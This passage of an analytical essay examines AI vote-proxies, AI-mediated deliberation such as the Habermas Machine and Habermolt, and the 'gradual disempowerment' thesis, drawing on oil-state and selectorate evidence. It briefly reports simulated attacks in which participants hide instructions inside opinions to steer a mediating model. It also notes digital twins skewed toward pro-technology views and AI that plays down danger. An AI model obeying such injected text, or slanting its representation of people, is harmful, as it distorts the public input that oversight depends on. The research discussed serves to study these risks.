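The model exaggerated real differences, making the gap between men and women about three times too large. Repeating the question didn't help, because the model gave the same answer all five times for more than 99 percent of voters. Leaving gender out of the 2020 profiles cut the largest gender error by 42 percent, but leaving out race made errors for racial groups worse. For the same election, telling the model not to under-represent racial communities roughly doubled the error for Native Americans.

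Errors that favour one side can change a result even if most predictions are right. Suppose 52 percent of a million people support an AI law and a model predicts each person's vote with 85 percent accuracy. If the errors are random, about 51.4 percent of the predicted votes favour the law (0.52 × 0.85 + 0.48 × 0.15), so it still passes. Now suppose the model counts 90,000 supporters as opponents and 60,000 opponents as supporters. It is still right 85 percent of the time, but predicted support falls to 49 percent and the law fails.

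Qi and colleagues left out people who had not voted, because there was no real vote to compare with the prediction. Their test provides little evidence of how well a model would represent non-voters, the people who most need representing. Researchers could survey non-voters to find out, but people who ignore politics often don't answer surveys.

Giving a model much more information about a person seems to help surprisingly little. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins by giving models people's answers to over 500 questions, then compared the twins with the real people on 164 new outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, models given only basic facts such as age and party scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. Newer models from several companies did no better overall. The twins were more accurate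 for people with more education and higher incomes, and worse at telling people apart on political questions than on most others. Their answers were also more favourable to technology than those of the people they represented, for example more accepting of algorithms in hiring, which is a serious fault in a proxy that might vote on AI policy.

### From mediator to delegate

AI can also help the people who do take part agree on a statement. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write their opinions on a question. One model drafts group statements, and another predicts how strongly each participant would endorse them. Participants criticise the leading draft, and the system revises it.

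*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that researchers tested AI mediation with 5,734 UK residents in 2023. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56 percent of the time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, notes that groups were less divided afterward and that the revised statements gave minority views somewhat more than their proportional weight.

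A 56 percent preference is modest, and a statement that most people like may avoid the dispute. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Participants can also cheat, and Gudiño-Rosero simulated attacks in which they hide instructions to the model inside an opinion to amplify one view or suppress another.

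The main limitation for a disengaged public is that people still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name that tries to remove this burden. An AI agent interviews each user once and keeps notes on her views. It then joins discussions without her, writes an opinion in her name and ranks the possible group statements. She can correct anything it has done, and she gets a weekly email asking her to review one of its actions.

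Of 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the rest may have been satisfied, but opinions written without the user were noticeably more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. This comparison is rough, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike, so letting people choose their own AI company may not solve the problem.

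People who try such agents quite like them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 746 Americans helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they argued directly with four AI agents, 6.9 when an agent argued for them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and decided alone. They found the first two about equally fair. However, 80 percent were at least moderately worried that somebody could manipulate the process.

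In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents instructed to write at length or cooperate less had more influence on the final budget. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude also had more influence than those running on models from four other companies. A citizen's influence could therefore depend on how she worded her instructions and which model she could afford.

### Whether a prediction can represent anyone

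Predicting someone's vote accurately doesn't give anyone permission to cast it. A husband who can predict his wife's vote 95 percent of the time still may not vote for her. A system could ask for permission first, as Habermolt does, but people who never think about AI policy would rarely sign up. The operator would then have to leave them out or represent them without their consent.

AI proxies are also hard to hold to account. Human delegates in the German Pirate Party knew that members could take their votes back, and seem to have been careful as a result. An AI proxy has no career or reputation to lose, so people have to put pressure on its operator. They can do that only if they notice a mistake, and Habermolt's users rarely corrected mistakes, even with a weekly reminder.

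The company running the agents may be the one that needs overseeing. Anthis and most of the other researchers work at Google DeepMind, and the agents that represented the 746 people and the agent that wrote the final budget all ran on Google's Gemini. The researchers recommend using such agents to amplify human input rather than replace it, and there is no sign that these ties to Google skewed the results. But in a real consultation on AI safety, Google would have a great deal at stake, and outsiders would struggle to detect a slight bias across millions of conversations.

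Another weakness of predicted votes is that they can't remove anyone from office. An official might still become more responsive if she concluded from them that a scandal would rouse voters who are quiet now. But she could also learn from them which favours to an AI company those voters would never notice.

Supporters reply that critics are comparing AI with an ideal. *The Generative Reasonable Person* argues for comparing it with what would otherwise happen, which may be no consultation at all or one that commercial interests have hijacked. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) similarly says that people already discuss politics on platforms whose algorithms are designed to hold their attention, so the choice is between AI designed to hold attention and AI designed for good discussion.

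This is a good argument for using AI to help people talk to each other, but it is less convincing for predicted votes, because officials can usually ask real people. Peng and colleagues calculate that averaging their twins' answers was about as accurate as averaging the answers of ten humans. A government that can afford to run a million proxies could poll 1,000 people instead. Proxies make more sense when polling is impractical, such as when officials face a new question every day or the question involves a company's confidential files. Even then, officials should treat the result as a rough estimate of public opinion and never as a vote.

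### How far people trust AI with politics

About half of American adults use chatbots, but only 8 percent were using them for information about the 2026 elections, according to a Pew survey of 5,273 people in October 2026 (Van Green, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026).

In its summer survey, AP-NORC asked how likely people would be to consider information factual if various sources had verified it.

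| Who verified it | Extremely or very likely | Not too or not at all likely |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 49 percent | 16 percent |
| An academic institution | 39 percent | 18 percent |
| Federal agencies | 19 percent | 35 percent |
| The media | 17 percent | 42 percent |
| A business | 13 percent | 42 percent |
| An AI bot or agent | 9 percent | 66 percent |

Attitudes may be changing. The share of adults who get information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day rose from 6 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2026. The share who trust it a great deal or quite a bit rose from 3 percent to 7 percent. But familiarity does not always bring support. Gudiño-Rosero notes that a candidate who promised to let AI run Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, won 4,013 votes for mayor in 2018, but the "AI mayor" won only 516 in 2022.

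Watchers who use AI to find a broken promise would therefore be unwise to rely on the AI's output alone when they tell the public. They will probably persuade more people if they publish the documents it found and ask independent scientists to check them.

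## What happens to oversight if governments depend less on their citizens

Persuading the public achieves little if the government has nothing to fear from the public. The arrangements in earlier sections can survive much inattention because people who ignore AI now could still vote, sue, strike or protest later. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that advanced AI could slowly take those options away, even if nobody intends it and the AI systems mostly do as they are told.

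### What governments need from people

Governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may give politicians even more reason to listen than elections do. They cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed people's money, work and military service.

| What a government needs | How this protects citizens | What AI could change |
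|---|---|---|
| Taxes | People who pay can demand a say in return | Most revenue could come from the profits of AI |
| Work | Officials can question or refuse bad orders | AI systems could run offices and draft laws |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders or let a government fall | Surveillance and autonomous weapons could replace many of them |
| Compliance | No government can force everyone to obey all the time | AI could predict unrest and stop it early |

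Suppose 80 percent of a government's revenue depends on people's work. If a quarter of workers go on strike, the government loses 20 percent of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. If only 10 percent of revenue depends on people's work, the same strike costs it 2.5 percent, and the government can probably wait until the strikers give up.

This could happen while people went on voting. The winners of elections might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. A government would also risk less by rolling back civil liberties. Each step could look sensible to officials at the time, because AI would be cheaper than staff, more likely to follow orders, and hard to refuse if rival countries were using it. Paying everyone an income from AI profits would protect people from poverty, but it would also make them dependent on a state that had less need of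 them.

The argument depends on AI replacing most human work, including that of soldiers and officials. That would be a huge change, since Kulveit and colleagues note that American workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century.

### The comparison with oil states

No government has yet been funded mainly by AI profits, so the nearest evidence comes from governments funded mainly by oil. Political scientists call these rentier states because their income is more like rent from property than taxes on work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains a parallel argument about AI by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who call it the "intelligence curse".

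There is good evidence that taxing people makes them more attentive to government. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* studied a large Congolese city that randomly assigned a property tax campaign across 356 neighbourhoods. The campaign raised the share of people who paid from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent. It also raised political participation, such as attending town hall meetings, by about 5 percentage points, or 31 percent. If governments stopped needing taxes on work, citizens might therefore watch them less, leaving governments and citizens more disengaged from each other.

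Taxing the income that a government hands out might not restore people's habit of demanding accountability. In another experiment, *Accountability and taxation*, people demanded more accountability when they had both earned the money and held it before it was taxed. People living on a basic income would have held the money but not earned it.

Cross-country evidence is much clearer for dictatorships than for democracies. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reports that most studies find oil helps authoritarian governments survive. At the time of the review, no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960.

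Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They argued that earlier researchers had mostly compared different countries over short periods, so something else about the oil states could explain their politics. When they compared countries with their own past, using data back to 1800, the link between oil and dictatorship disappeared or reversed. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The big oil change* (2014) that this might be right for the years before the 1970s, but that the same data show a strong link between oil and dictatorship since about 1980. In the 1970s, many governments seized their oil industries and began to collect profits that had gone to foreign companies.

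The reply is fairly convincing, because a ruler can't buy support with money that goes to a foreign company. But Ross took part in the dispute he is judging, and it is easier to find a turning point in data you have already seen than to predict one.

Democracies seem much harder to damage. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) studied 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They found that greater dependence on natural resources made an autocracy less likely to become democratic, but had no appreciable effect on whether a democracy survived. They point to Canada, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had all built strong institutions before they found huge oil reserves. Ross is more cautious because there are few oil-rich democracies to study.

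Weaker democracies may be more exposed. Brazil has a rule that distributes offshore oil royalties among municipalities almost at random. In *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026) found that this money helped incumbents win re-election where institutions were weak. But critics can blame oil too readily. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll conclude that Guyana's recent democratic troubles come from its winner-take-all elections and deep ethnic divisions.

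So the oil comparison gives good reason to worry that AI could help dictators stay in power, and much less reason to expect established democracies to fail. It may still understate the danger to democracies, because oil money can replace citizens' taxes but not their work. Norway's government needs Norwegians to police its streets and run its ministries, however much oil it sells, while a government with capable enough AI might not need people for those jobs.

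AI profits may also be harder to collect than oil profits. In Wossnig's simulated economy (*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, 2026), much of the lasting gain from AI goes to foreign owners as licence fees, which taxes on companies, robots or computing largely miss. A country that imports its AI could then end up short of money and still dependent on its citizens' taxes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (*Position*, 2026) are more hopeful about taxing AI use at the point of sale, in the customer's country. They want governments to introduce this tax early, while governments still have reasons to look after people. But if Andersen and Ross are right about the 1970s, the governments that succeed in collecting AI profits are also the ones that can most easily ignore their citizens.

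### What happens when a ruler needs fewer supporters

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explained in 2003 why it matters how many people a ruler depends on. In their selectorate theory, the selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the supporters the leader can't do without. Leaders stay in power by keeping the coalition happy with private favours, which only supporters get, or with public goods, such as clean air, which everyone gets.

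Suppose a ruler has a budget of 1,000, which she can either divide among her supporters as favours or spend on an agency that tests AI systems and is worth 30 to every resident. If she needs 100 supporters, each would get favours worth 10, so they prefer the agency, which also benefits everyone else. If she needs only 10, each would get favours worth 100, so they prefer the favours. The switch comes at about 33 supporters (1,000 ÷ 30). In a country of 10,000 people, a ruler who needs only 10 supporters would give them 1,000 in total, and residents would lose an agency worth 300,000 to them.

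Supporters in a small coalition also have a strong reason to stay loyal. If a challenger would pick ten new supporters at random from the 10,000 residents, a current supporter who helps him has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen. She would risk 100 for an expected return of 0.1. If the challenger needed half the population, her chance would be one in two.

The theory's logic is stronger than its statistical support. In 2008 Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that several of its main results did not hold up once they controlled properly for how democratic each country was. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues defended the theory with new tests.

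Low turnout can shrink the coalition a candidate needs to win, even without AI. In a two-candidate race in a district of 100,000 adults, the winner needs just over 30,000 votes if turnout is 60 percent, but only about 5,000 if it is 10 percent. Ignoring the 90,000 who didn't vote is still risky as long as a scandal could bring them back to the polls. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, this risk could fade too, because the government would need less of what angry voters could withhold.

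An engaged minority is also cheaper to buy off than a mass movement. Suppose 20 campaigners are the only people demanding the testing agency, which is worth 30 to each of them. If they care only about themselves, the ruler can satisfy them with favours worth 31 each, or 620 in total, which is within her budget. Satisfying 2,000 campaigners the same way would cost 62,000. Favours other than bribes, such as a research grant, a seat on an advisory committee or early access to a government AI system, could also make a critic more patient.

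Even incorruptible insiders may come to benefit from keeping other people out. If ten people share 1,000, admitting an eleventh cuts each share from 100 to about 91, and expanding the group to 100 people cuts it to 10. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) models this incentive alongside an opposing one, in which insiders might share power to make better decisions because, by Condorcet's jury theorem, larger groups can judge more accurately. But if an AI system could give them good answers without their consulting anyone, they would lose that reason to let others in.

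Most AI campaigners today would welcome more supporters, who bring influence and donations. The incentive to exclude people is stronger where places are limited, such as in private meetings with a minister. An expert whom officials consult because few others understand the subject has some reason to keep calling it too technical for the public.

### Whether people could come back

Oil states offer some evidence that a government can become more responsive again. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production had fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries without falling oil production also became more democratic in those decades, but relative to the general trend, the increase was still about 9 points on a 100-point scale after 15 years.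 Government revenue fell and pro-democracy protests became more common, as the theory of the resource curse predicts, though Andersen and colleagues are cautious about the cause. Even after these gains, the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

Unlike an oil field, AI is unlikely to run out, so people who wanted their influence back would have to win it from a government that still didn't need them. They might also have lost the skills to do so.

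Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how those skills could disappear. AI systems that compete for attention push dramatic crises to the top of the agenda. Officials respond by moving experts from long-term work to emergencies, then hand more decisions to AI because people seem slow. Eventually nobody in government understands the decisions well enough to challenge them. Sahoo represents people's capacity to challenge AI in year *t* as *C*ₜ:

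*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ × (1 − 0.08 × *D*ₜ − 0.09 × *U*ₜ)

In Sahoo's model, if officials hand every decision to AI and use none of their own skills, capacity falls by 17 percent a year, and half of it is gone in under four years. In the simulations, recovery becomes impossible after 15 to 20 years under the main assumptions, and after 8 to 50 years under others.

Sahoo's model is a theoretical argument that takes its rates of decline from studies of other things, such as outsourcing and memory. Its equation also has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. As one would expect from this, the simulations reach a point of no return whichever rates he chooses.

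Sahoo's one historical test is also weak. He calculates that American federal spending on preventing problems fell by 39 percent between 2007 and 2024, to $92 billion, and never recovered after the financial crisis. But AI was not making those budget decisions for most of that time. He also says the $92 billion was about 52 percent of all federal spending, which can't be right because the government spent more than $6 trillion in 2024.

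It is still reasonable to worry about lost skills, but a few people who keep them could make rebuilding much easier. Suppose an agency has gone from 45 skilled evaluators to five, and each can train two newcomers every three years. If nobody leaves, the agency will have 15 evaluators after three years and 45 after six. If it had no evaluators left, it would have to hire from the companies it regulates or start from nothing. An engaged minority may therefore be worth keeping because it could train others later, even if it can't win any arguments now.

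Institutions can also adapt to public disengagement in ways that make it harder for people to get involved again. If officials have spent ten years treating AI proxies' predicted votes as public opinion, they may tell a crowd outside the building that the system has already counted its views. Legislatures can undo such arrangements, as Texas did when it moved school elections to busier election days, but only if somebody with power wants the public to return.

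Oversight can also be too slow. Suppose an automated system makes 10,000 benefit decisions a day and gets 1 percent of them wrong. If a court takes 18 months to rule against it, the system will have made about 55,000 wrong decisions. The government can repay the lost benefits but can't undo the harm of going without them. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights and thousands of people copy them, the government has no comparable remedy. Sahoo proposes deliberately slowing some important decisions so that people keep the ability to make them. This seems most worthwhile for irreversible decisions, because every delay has drawbacks and rival countries may not accept it.

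### Reasons to doubt the argument

People already keep their rights when the economy doesn't need their work. Most pensioners don't work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security* explains this with an economic model in which political pressure takes time, and older people have more reason to spend their time on politics because it is worth less in the labour market. By this logic, people who lost their jobs to AI might become more politically active. Pensioners don't get everything they want, though, and an article in The Political Quarterly calls the evidence that Britain's economy is run for the old "rather mixed".

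Alaskans show that people can also defend money they did not earn. The state has long relied heavily on oil, has no income tax, and pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of voters rejected using some of the fund's earnings to help balance the state budget.

Neither example fully answers Kulveit and colleagues. Pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, which is another reason for their success in the same economic model. Alaska belongs to a country whose federal courts and army do not depend on Alaskan oil. Both examples show that a group can keep its power after the economy stops depending on it, but not that everyone could do so at once. Still, courts and elections have survived large changes in who does the work, and it would be a mistake to assume that they rest only on bargaining power.

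The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that if AI systems are well aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people want, every citizen could have an assistant that explained what the government was doing and argued for their interests. Such assistants would help citizens find out what the government does and judge it. They would help much less with sanctions, because a government that can safely ignore badly informed voters may be able to ignore them even when they are well informed. The essay also describes a future in which most people choose AI that plays down the danger, because they don't want to hear about it.

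The essay also argues that competition probably wouldn't force leaders to give up control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, their leaders have strong reasons to avoid losing power, and they could use AI to help them reach agreements. How hard it would be to hold back depends on how much growth a country would give up. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one keeps people in charge and grows by 2 percent a year. If the other hands control to AI and grows by 3 percent a year, its economy will be about a third larger after 30 years, a gap many countries could accept. If it grows by 10 percent a year, its economy will be nearly ten times as large, and few governments would accept that.

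A gradual problem also gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help. That is a good reason not to panic, but there is still a case for acting early, because laws protecting people's influence are easiest to pass while they still have it.

The essay concedes that governments could lose their incentive to serve citizens, and that power could end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. It mainly disputes whether those people would lose control too, which it guesses is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. For oversight, the concession matters more than the objections, because if a few dozen people control the AI and nobody else can make them change course, meaningful oversight has already ended.

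### What evidence would favour each side

The clearest test would be to compare democracies as their revenue shifts from taxes on work to taxes on AI. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the governments that shift furthest should be the first to restrict protest, ignore court orders or cut support for people without jobs. If legal rights and votes are enough to protect citizens' influence, those governments should behave much like the others, and people who lose their jobs should keep about as much influence as pensioners have. Researchers would need to compare each country with its own past, as Haber and Menaldo did, because governments that were already becoming authoritarian might also be quicker to adopt AI.

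If a democracy replaced many of its soldiers and police with machines and continued to tolerate large protests, that would also be good evidence for the critics. A series of crackdowns soon after such changes would support the thesis.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex laws become and how much AI does in courts, policymaking and security. Sahoo suggests counting how often people challenge AI recommendations. That count could fall because officials have stopped checking or because the AI has stopped making mistakes. An auditor could tell which by planting known errors. If officials caught 90 out of 100 planted errors one year and 40 out of 100 five years later, they would be losing the ability to oversee the system, even if its real advice had improved.
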